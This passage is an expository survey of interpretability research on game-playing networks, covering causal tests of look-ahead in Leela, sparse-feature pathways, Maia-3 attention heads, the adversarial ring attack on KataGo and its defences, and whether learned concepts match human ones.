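With the improved policy head, the next search runs fewer simulations on bad captures and more on what happens after good ones, so it can find consequences further ahead. The results become new training targets. McGrath and colleagues say this kind of training explains the one-move look-ahead suggested by the mate-threat probes.

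Not every concept has to take this route. The value head learns from game results, so it could detect the advantage of an extra rook even if the policy head learned nothing. Lovering and colleagues point out that the network could have represented the Hex patterns first, through the value head, and only later enabled the search to use them, but their measurements favour the search using the patterns first. In chess, the value head uses material before the policy head adopts standard openings, so the influence may have run from game results to the value head, then to the search, and then to the policy head.

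McGrath and colleagues did not compare AlphaZero's chess play with and without search on the same concepts at each checkpoint. Researchers could do this using positions with a hanging queen, recording when in training the search begins to capture the queen, when the policy head does so alone, and when a probe can predict that the capture is possible.

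## Whether the network uses the concepts it encodes

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes of AlphaZero measure correlation, not causation. The probes can show that a layer encodes a concept, but not that the network's outputs depend on that encoding. Testing this requires changing the encoding and seeing whether the outputs change.

### Why it is hard to change one concept alone

Researchers can change the position itself, but then other concepts usually change too. In McGrath and colleagues' example of the pinned queen, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Removing the attacking piece would change the material balance, and blocking its line with a pawn would change the pawn structure. If the network's evaluation shifts, any of these changes could be the reason.

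Researchers can instead leave the position alone and edit the activations from which a probe reads the concept, which tests more directly whether later layers use them. McGrath and colleagues warn, however, that such an edit may push the network into a state that never occurs in real positions, where later layers produce nonsense. In an invented example, one activation is 1 when the queen can be captured, another is 1 when a rook has a clear line to the queen, and the two are equal in every real position. Setting only the first to 0 creates a combination that never occurred in training. The output might then change because the combination is abnormal, even if the network normally ignores the edited activation.

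### Convolutional and transformer networks

Most causal tests of chess networks use Leela, whose current networks are transformers. AlphaZero's network was convolutional, as are some other versions of Leela. The main tests come from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million weights.

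A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads. For each board position, a head computes a 64×64 table of weights, which determine how much information each square takes from every other square. A small network called an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") then processes each square separately.

| | AlphaZero | Leela version in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the trunk | 20 | 15 |
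| Numbers per square | 256 | 768 |
| Reach of one layer | Two squares in each direction | The whole board |
| Weights that connect squares | The same in every position | Computed for each position |
| Information in the input about how pieces move | None | The squares that some piece could reach from each square in one move |

Leela's training signals are similar to AlphaZero's. An earlier network produced Leela's training data by playing games with search, and Leela learned to predict the search's move probabilities and the results of the games. Leela therefore provides some evidence of what a network can learn from these signals, but a convolutional network like AlphaZero's may compute the same things differently.

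### Activation patching on one position

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on another position. One of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used shows how it works. White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues compared this position with a "corrupted" version that differs only on h6, a square on the same file as the mating rook. The procedure has four steps:

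1. Run Leela on the original position and record the probability p of the knight move, expressed as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Run Leela on the corrupted position, where the knight move is no longer good, and save all the activations.
3. Run Leela on the original position again, but at one layer replace the 768 numbers on one square, such as h4, with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
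4. Record how far the log odds of the knight move have fallen.

Repeating the last two steps for every square and layer shows where the network holds information that its choice depends on. In this puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones.

The effects of h6 and g6 are unsurprising. The two inputs differ only on h6, so the whole difference starts there. The policy head computes a move's score from the final activations on its starting and landing squares, so g6 has to matter at the end. But the current move doesn't involve h4, where White's rook lands after Black replies, so the effect there suggests that Leela's choice of the knight move depends on information about the later rook move.

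Patching partly avoids the problem of abnormal activations, because the replacement activations come from running the network on a legal position. They can still be inconsistent with the activations on the other 63 squares.

The result also depends on the corruption. If the corruption changed the position drastically, patching would affect almost everything. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes for each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly affected a much weaker chess network, so the remaining differences are ones the weaker network mostly misses. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, cites a comparison of patching methods in which the choice of corruption and replacement values changed the conclusions about the same model and data. The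 study therefore used six types of intervention instead of one.

### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching on 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and the weaker network doesn't. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, they also recorded the largest effect among the other squares, excluding the corrupted square and the landing squares of the player's two moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

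They then looked for attention heads that carry this information. When they patched the heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. Through this head, the best move's landing square often receives information from the next move's landing square, such as g6 from h4. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this link had the highest of the head's 4,096 weights. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

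Other heads follow the way pieces move. Of Leela's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 whose weights concentrate on squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. To test whether Leela uses these heads to work out the effects of a future move, they blocked them from carrying information away from the square where the next move lands. In the example, this would mean cutting the rook heads' links from h4 to every square except d4, where the rook starts. Leela could still register the rook's move to h4, but not what the rook attacks from there.

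This test used only puzzles that continue beyond the player's next move. In 60% of them, the intervention lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These controls make it less likely that the drop came simply from disrupting the network.

They also trained a probe to predict where the player's next move would land. Unlike the linear probes used on AlphaZero, it combines activations from two squares. Let h_t be the activations on the best move's landing square t, and h_y those on a candidate square y. The score of y is

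(U h_y) · (V h_t)

where U and V are matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32. A softmax over the 64 squares turns the scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe named the right square in 92% of the test puzzles, compared with 15% for probes of a network with random weights. This result is more informative together with the patching results, because they show that Leela's output depends on the same square.

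Jenner and colleagues found similar effects when they measured the value head's probability of a win instead of the policy head's move probability. This would be expected if the effects arise in the trunk that both heads share.

All these results come from unusual positions. The puzzles had to be hard for the weaker network, Leela had to solve them, and the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the best move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of puzzles before selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. Jenner and colleagues therefore don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they don't describe the full algorithm.

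### Longer lines and other types of puzzle

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's own third and fourth. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though higher than for a random network, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

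The study also found that L12H12 is less general than the averages suggest. It is the most important head when the opponent captures on the square where the best move landed and the player's next move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the opponent replies on a different square, no single head has a strong effect. Leela may therefore use several specialised mechanisms, or distribute the computation over so many heads that patching one changes little.

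Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. The later study used 609 puzzles with an alternative line and corrupted the squares that mattered for one of the two lines. Leela often switched to the other line, which suggests that its network had information about both.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the original tests on 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output doesn't. It found a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects, so learned preferences can override look-ahead that is working normally.

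### Replacing Leela's parts with sparse features

Patching a whole square can show that Leela depends on the information there, but not what that information is. Lin and colleagues therefore approximated each part of a newer Leela network with features that people can often interpret. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders and used a similar method to replace the attention heads with units that each carry a single number between squares. Each replacement layer has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. The replacements explained at least 60% of the variation in the original parts' outputs, so they leave out some of the computation.

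Lin and colleagues tested a feature by changing its contribution in the original network:

h̃ = h + α·a·d

Here h contains the activations at some layer, a is the feature's strength, d is the direction it adds, and α sets the size of the change. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution. The researchers measured how changing a feature affects the probability of a move and the strength of later features. They then drew a graph for each move, showing the most influential features and the effects between them. They call this graph a reasoning pathway.

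In the main case study, White can give checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. A white bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. This Leela network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but here it gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a capture with the f-pawn and 26.1% to an exchange of queens on d7.

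Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut these links, the probability of the mate fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. They attribute the small effect to the presence of similar features in several layers. Subtracting the three features' contributions with α = −2 reduced the probability to 0.7%. However, this setting reverses the contributions, which may create activations that no real position produces, so the fall to 0.7% is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

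The test of Black's rook is more convincing. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook covers along its rank. The feature was active on g7, which the rook protects, but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also protected h7. The probability of the mate fell to 9.32%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 disappeared. An activation of this strength had already occurred in the same position, and the output changed in the direction a chess player would expect.

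Another feature marks the player's own pawns. Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2 from the board, and in a separate test left the pawn in place but removed the feature on g2. The results were almost the same:

| Move | Original | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
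| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The two kinds of intervention have different weaknesses, so their agreement helps with the problem that McGrath and colleagues described. The feature evidently carries most of the information about the pawn that this decision depends on.

It is less clear why the pawn has such an influence. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn protects the white queen on h3, so without it the network treats the queen as exposed and assigns a higher probability to moving her. To support this, they weakened a feature for queen exchanges that responds to whether the queen is protected, which raised the probability of the mate by 3.62 percentage points and that of the exchange on d7 by 2.03. But removing the pawn feature raised the probability of the mate by about 62 points and almost eliminated the exchange, which is also a queen move, so their explanation can account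 for only a small part of the pawn feature's effect.

### How separate the pathways are

Lin and colleagues used three measures to compare the pathways for Leela's two most probable moves in a position.

- **Path overlap** is the number of features in both pathways divided by the number in either, counting the 100 most influential for each move. The average was 7.05%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100. Random sets of features had an overlap of 0.17%.
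- **Path cohesion** is the average relative change in a later feature when an earlier feature in the same pathway is removed.
- **Path coupling** is the same average for pairs of features from different pathways.

The overlap fell to 1.63% when Leela strongly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7% when both moves began on the same square. In the positions with a strong preference, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela evaluates different moves largely in parallel.

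Those positions are not ideal for the comparison because the two moves' probabilities differ by at least 80 percentage points, which leaves the less probable move at 10% or less. Lin and colleagues preferred moves above 25% when they examined individual pathways, because smaller probabilities make the effects noisier. The influential features also concentrate on a move's starting and landing squares in deeper layers, at least partly because the policy head uses only those two squares to score a move.

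Their pathways also add to the evidence for look-ahead. In a position where White again sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4, features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and another feature in the last layers carried this information to g6.

### Heads that matter more at higher skill

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, a network that takes a rating as one of its inputs, so the same weights can imitate weak or strong players. Earlier work on Maia-2 had found that probes could predict chess concepts about equally well at every rating, even though the network's moves changed considerably. Litman tested which parts of Maia-3 affect its move scores at each rating.

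He removed the output of each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in a move's score before the softmax. He then calculated the average depth of the effects:

C = Σ l·mₗ / Σ mₗ

where mₗ is the total size of the changes from removing heads in layer l. For example, if layer 2 contributes 0.6 and layer 5 contributes 0.2, C is 2.75. If layer 5's contribution then grows to 0.6, C rises to 3.5, even though layer 2 contributes as much as before.

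Litman focused on forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps. For knight forks, one head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect, while the effects of two later heads grew four- to eightfold. One of the later heads connects squares a knight's move apart.

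The average depth also rose for blunders that leave a piece hanging, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers. Maia-3 plays these blunders less often at higher ratings, so growing confidence in a move cannot be the only cause. The shift was similar for mates in one, two and three moves, so it did not grow with puzzle difficulty. Litman found a similar trend when measuring the layer at which a fork's score first reaches 75% of its final value.

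These results show that fork scores depend on particular heads, but they don't show that those heads compute the concept of a fork. For example, a head could locate valuable pieces, and removing it would then affect many other moves as well as forks. *Chessformer* (2026) describes features in Maia-3 that correspond more directly to forks and pins, but its evidence is correlational because it interprets the features from the positions and squares where they are most active.

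Maia-3 is also weaker evidence about AlphaZero than Leela is, because it is trained to imitate human players. It can learn the pattern of a fork from the moves of people who already know it, whereas a self-play network has to learn from its own games that forks win material. Changing the rating also differs from comparing checkpoints, because all of Maia-3's weights stay the same.

### The evidence for legal moves, threats and material

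The table separates interventions on trained networks from evidence that rests on probes, patterns or fitted formulas.

| Concept | Evidence from interventions | Correlational evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Othello-GPT: edits to its internal board change the predicted legal moves. Leela: blocking piece-movement heads lowers the probability of the right move | AlphaZero: move patterns in the activations, probes for checks and pins |
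| Threats | Leela: look-ahead to mating moves, the bishop and rook features in one case study. Maia-3: heads that affect fork scores | AlphaZero: probes for queen captures and mate threats. Maia-3: features for forks and pins |
| Material | Leela: a feature that marks the presence of a pawn | AlphaZero: probes for the material difference, piece weights fitted to the value head |

The causal evidence from chess is about how pieces move, not whether moves are legal. Jenner and colleagues measured the probability Leela gave to a good move that was already legal. Leela's policy head sets the scores of illegal moves to negative infinity before the softmax, so its final probabilities can't show whether an intervention made the network worse at distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones. Leela's input also includes information about how pieces move. Othello-GPT provides a more direct test, but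 it learned from lists of legal moves and plays a different game.

In a chess network trained on the same signals as AlphaZero, the causal evidence is strongest for threats. The look-ahead results cover thousands of puzzles, and interventions on specific features agree with them. This evidence makes it more plausible that AlphaZero's network also uses the mate threats that probes detect. But AlphaZero's network has a convolutional trunk without attention heads, so it would need another way to carry information from a future move's landing square to the current move's landing square.

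The causal evidence is weakest for material. The pawn feature in Leela marks where a pawn stands, and removing it changed the move choice by affecting the tactics around the pawn, not the count of pieces. The fitted piece weights don't identify which activations produce AlphaZero's value prediction. The experiments with changed rules and additional input planes were interventions on the training of new networks, not on material inside a trained one.

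Activation patching would also work on AlphaZero, because its trunk has 256 numbers for every square at every layer. To test material, researchers could remove a pawn that plays little part in the position and record how the activations and the value prediction change. They could then run the original position and add to its activations only the part of the change that affects the material probe. If the value prediction fell by about as much as it did when the pawn was removed, this would be evidence that the value head depends on the material balance that the probe detects.

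## Where the learned concepts fail or differ from human ones

Training keeps a feature in AlphaZero's network if it helps predict game results and search's move probabilities in the positions sampled during training, even if it is wrong elsewhere. The feature can therefore be a shortcut that matches the real concept in nearly every game but differs from it in rare cases.

The loss does little to remove such errors. Suppose a shortcut gives the right value in 999 positions out of 1,000, and in the remaining one the value head predicts a certain win for the player who loses. The squared error in that position is (−1 − 1)² = 4, the largest possible, but it adds only 0.004 to the average loss. The correction is even weaker because the tanh output multiplies the gradient by 1 − v², which is close to zero when the predicted value v is near 1. A more accurate rule may also need weights and layers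 that would reduce the loss more if used for something else.

### Circular groups in Go

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so playing well depends on knowing roughly how many liberties each group has.

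In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A simple patch prevented this. The next adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured it.

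With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo plays far better than any human, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. Deeper search reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million simulations per move and 72% of 50 with ten million. The adversary loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

For most of a lost game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win. That confidence often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Search is a poor remedy partly because, until a line of play reaches the capture, it relies on a value head that still rates the ring as safe.

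People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the study, learned it from the adversary's games. According to *Human games*, a collection of the study's game records, he used it to beat the strongest bot then available on a Go server in 14 of 15 games.

KataGo has extra training targets and some hand-made inputs that AlphaZero lacks, but other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero (a Go program, not the chess engine) and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these low rates are remarkable, because both programs are superhuman and amateurs can beat the adversary.

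### A possible miscount of liberties

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Because convolutions are local, a simple way for them to count liberties is to add them up along the connected stones. In symbols, the message from a stone s to its neighbour t could be

m(s→t) = ℓ(s) + Σ m(u→s)

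Here ℓ(s) is the number of empty points next to s, and the sum covers every stone u connected to s except t. The group's total is any one stone's own liberties plus the messages from all its neighbours. If four stones in a row have 2, 0, 1 and 1 liberties, the second stone receives 2 from one side and 1 + 1 from the other, which gives the correct total of 4.

On a ring, the messages keep circulating, so the same liberties are counted repeatedly. In a hypothetical example, a ring of 24 stones has three liberties, each next to a single stone, and every convolution moves the messages on by one stone. After 24 steps, a stone with no liberties of its own has received all three from each direction, so its count is 6. The count rises to 12 after 48 steps and 18 after 72. The group then looks very safe, although the opponent needs only three moves to capture it.

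To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few to make the extra computation worthwhile. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common, and a few layers can recognise them as a whole.

Wu supported the idea with edited positions. When he broke the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. The network also handled other problems with liberties inside a group correctly, so the ring itself seems to matter. He found the same misjudgements in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program.

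Wang and colleagues compared the activations in KataGo's network for two positions that differ by one stone, which completes the ring in only one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few planes in layer 26 differed strongly. A version of KataGo trained on ring positions differed from the original in much the same planes. This links those planes to the weakness, but it doesn't establish that they count liberties.

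Wu was only a little over 70% confident in the general explanation and said he had no direct confirmation. Miscounting eyes, the enclosed empty points that protect a group, could have similar effects. Two separate eyes make a group permanently safe, so a network that counted one eye twice would badly overrate the group's safety.

One could test this by fitting a linear probe for the number of liberties on ordinary positions and then applying it to large rings. If Wu is right, the probe's estimate should be too high on complete rings and about right on broken ones. Testing the probe only on ordinary games would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut and the true count agree in nearly all of them.

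### How far retraining has helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 simulations per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring attack.

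Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer KataGo networks and two other defences. In each of nine rounds of the first, a defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender. The second replaced the convolutions with a vision transformer, whose attention heads can connect distant points directly. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

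| Defending network | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
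| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence worked better against familiar attacks than against new ones, but the rows don't measure steady progress or decline, because the attackers differ and some trained longer than others. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers in the series but lost to rings with a different shape or a different group inside. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle. The "gift" attack, which doesn't need a ring, induces KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing.

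The transformer's failure weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions, but not his point about rare data. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may cause the vulnerability, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reports a significant drop in the attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

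The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, so the results don't show whether its 2026 networks still have the weakness. They do suggest that a network can pass every known test of a concept without having learned a general version of it.

### When Leela finds a move and drops it

A network can also compute the right answer and then fail to use it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined this in the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues had studied, by working out which move each layer favours. The method, known as the logit lens, has three steps:

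1. Run Leela on a position and keep the activations on all 64 squares after some layer.
2. Set everything that the later attention heads and MLPs would add to zero, but keep the later layers' rescaling steps.
3. Pass the result to the policy head and read off the move probabilities.

These early readings are meaningful, because the chess they produce improves with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the estimated Elo rating rose from 351 for the encoded input to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network.

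In one puzzle, the right move is a knight sacrifice on g3 that forces mate in two. The encoded input favours queen moves, and the early layers favour captures. The network favours checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12, and it favours the sacrifice only in the final output.

In other puzzles, the right move ranks first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The study calls these "forgotten puzzles". One example is another mate in two, where the final output gives the right move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the single link that carries information about the later mating move back to the first move lowered this probability to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore supporting the right move, but something else outweighed it.

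Of the forgotten puzzles in the main test, 87.3% involve a sacrifice in the right line, and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3%, Leela replaces a forcing move with a quiet one. In 63.4%, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, so in most cases the last MLP demotes it.

The study attributes this to learned preferences for safe play. Sacrifices usually lose, so a general bias against them would improve predictions in ordinary games. By Stockfish's scores, the moves that the late layers prefer do more than those of earlier layers to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

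To test the explanation, the researchers used ordinary positions to find a direction in the activations that makes Leela favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half the activations' average length. On 10,000 general puzzles, Leela's success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, the shift recovered 71.7%. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

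This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism. With the shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than restore forgotten answers. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so almost any push towards aggression might help. The study acknowledges that its results don't show precisely how the network implements the preference.

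The training objective would have favoured the right moves over the safe ones if Leela had trained on the forgotten puzzles. The researchers ran Leela's self-play search on these puzzles to get the move probabilities that the policy head would have had to learn. The right move received 93.1% on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions most likely never occurred in Leela's games, so the network applied a preference for safe moves that it had learned from ordinary positions and that didn't fit these ones.

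### Do the concepts support "natural abstractions"?

Despite these failures, many of AlphaZero's features resemble human ones. Some researchers explain this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that certain concepts suit a domain so well that any good learner will find them. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, argued that McGrath and colleagues' study has interesting implications for the hypothesis. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet its concepts are fairly interpretable and its piece values are close to the conventional ones. Mini added that this isn't very surprising, because chess is something of a toy example.

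The agreement between separate training runs fits the hypothesis, as do the piece values in the chess variants. Nobody had much experience of chess with sideways-moving pawns, so AlphaZero's higher estimate of the pawn must have come from the rules rather than from people.

Researchers chose most of the concepts they tested, so their probes could reveal only overlaps with human chess. McGrath and colleagues also searched for patterns without using human labels, but most of those they found in the later layers remained unexplained. A network could have far more concepts that no probe tests than concepts it shares with people.

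People also invented chess and revised its rules over centuries, perhaps partly because they liked games in which human concepts work. The variants don't remove this objection, since each changes only a small part of the same game. A better test would use games with randomly generated rules. If networks with different architectures and training methods learned the same features in such games, human taste could not be the reason.

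Another reason material is a weak test of the hypothesis is that a learner could hardly miss it, since it is so easy to compute from the input and so closely tied to the game's result. King safety is a stronger test because measuring it requires choosing which threats and squares to combine.

The Go failure seems to be evidence against the idea of natural abstractions. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* makes this argument, and a commenter on the post developed it. A natural abstraction should be easier to learn than a slightly wrong version of it. Liberties are a clear concept in a game with simple rules, but if Wu's account is right, KataGo learned something that matches liberties in almost all normal play and differs enough elsewhere for a weak player to win.

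Wu replied that two simple concepts are involved. One is the set of empty points next to a group, which is mathematically more elegant. The other is the sum that stones pass along to their neighbours, which is easier to compute because it needs less memory. Ordinary games contain very little data that distinguishes the two concepts, so a network can learn one instead of the other just because it is slightly easier. Another commenter defended a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which networks approach natural concepts only if their designers also train them to be robust.

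Wu's reply implies that what counts as "natural" depends on the learner's architecture and data. It also complicates arguments based on agreement between networks, including agreement between two AlphaZero runs. Several independently trained Go programs misjudge rings in the same way, so a feature can recur because the programs share a training method, even when the feature is wrong.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

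If human and machine concepts only partly overlap, some of AlphaZero's may be useful to people who don't yet have them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such concepts and tried to teach them to top players (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in a journal in 2025).

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It must be useful for a task, and it must contain nothing irrelevant. In the network they represent it as a direction v in one layer's activations, which they find by solving

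minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to constraints that describe the concept

As in the linear probes, the L1 norm keeps most entries of v at zero. For a concept visible in a single position, such constraints could require v·z, where z is the list of activations, to be higher for every example with the concept than for every example without it. Schut and colleagues also looked for "dynamic" concepts, which explain a sequence of moves. For these they used AlphaZero's search tree as well as its network, because the reason for a plan may become clear only several moves later.

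They then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. A concept counted as novel if it contained information present in the activations from AlphaZero's games but missing in the activations from human games. It counted as teachable if another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it and do better on a related task.

Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, most players would continue their kingside attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and begins regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers say this is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

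After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, the grandmasters found its moves more often than before. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. The concepts were often unusual combinations of familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues suspect that humans rule out some of these combinations because they have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions.

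The result suggests that AlphaZero's network contains chess knowledge that strong players lack but can learn. It doesn't show how much of the network's knowledge is of this kind. The teachability filter removed concepts that another system couldn't learn, and the linear method could miss concepts that no single direction represents. Four players are also a small sample, and agreeing with AlphaZero on selected puzzles may not mean better tournament results.

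"Novel" also has a limited meaning here. A concept may be missing from human games because people don't know it, or because they know it but rarely get the chance to use it. The queen retreat looks more like the first case, since players reach such positions and choose a different move.

### Does the network value material?

If AlphaZero's network relies on material or mobility, whether it also values them depends on what happens when they stop predicting the result. Schut and colleagues distinguish terminal from instrumental goals. In their account, every plan has the same terminal goal, the best possible result, while capturing a piece or controlling more of the board is an instrumental goal that fits a particular position.

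The training signal supports this account, because the value head's weight on material lasts only as long as it improves the prediction. Take a value head that computes v = tanh(wM), where M is +1 for an extra pawn and −1 for a missing one, and let w be 0.2. Suppose the rules change so that the pawn no longer affects the result, and wins and losses are equally common. The average derivative of the squared error with respect to w is then

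2 × 0.197 × (1 − 0.197²) ≈ 0.38

The gradient with respect to w is positive until w reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering w. Nothing in the network preserves its old estimate of the pawn's value. The different piece values in the chess variants also show that these estimates depend on game results, although those networks started from random weights and had no earlier estimates to replace.

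But correcting the proxy requires further training on positions where it fails. If the weights stay fixed, the value head in the example will still rate the extra pawn at 0.197 under the new rules, and the program will make concessions to win it. In unfamiliar positions, the program follows the learned proxy, whatever the training was meant to achieve. This happened in Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the training target would have favoured the winning move but the network ranked a safer one higher.

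Some habits persist even in positions that aren't rare. In Hex, agents make pointless moves once a win is secure, and training doesn't remove these moves because they don't change the result. A preference can therefore persist either because it helps the agent win or because it never matters in training, and probes of ordinary games may not distinguish the two.

Search lets the full program correct some of the network's errors, because it follows the actual rules and can reveal that a move which wins material loses the game. With enough search, Leela solved the forgotten puzzles, and KataGo lost somewhat fewer games to the ring attack. A player who valued safety or large groups for their own sake would keep them even after discovering that they lead to defeat. By this test, the programs treat them as means to winning, but only when the search reaches far enough to expose the conflict.

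The network alone has no comparable check, and its policy and value heads can disagree. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move its policy head preferred. The policy head favoured safety in positions where the value head, using the same trunk, rated the sacrifice as better. There is therefore no single answer to what the network values in such a position.
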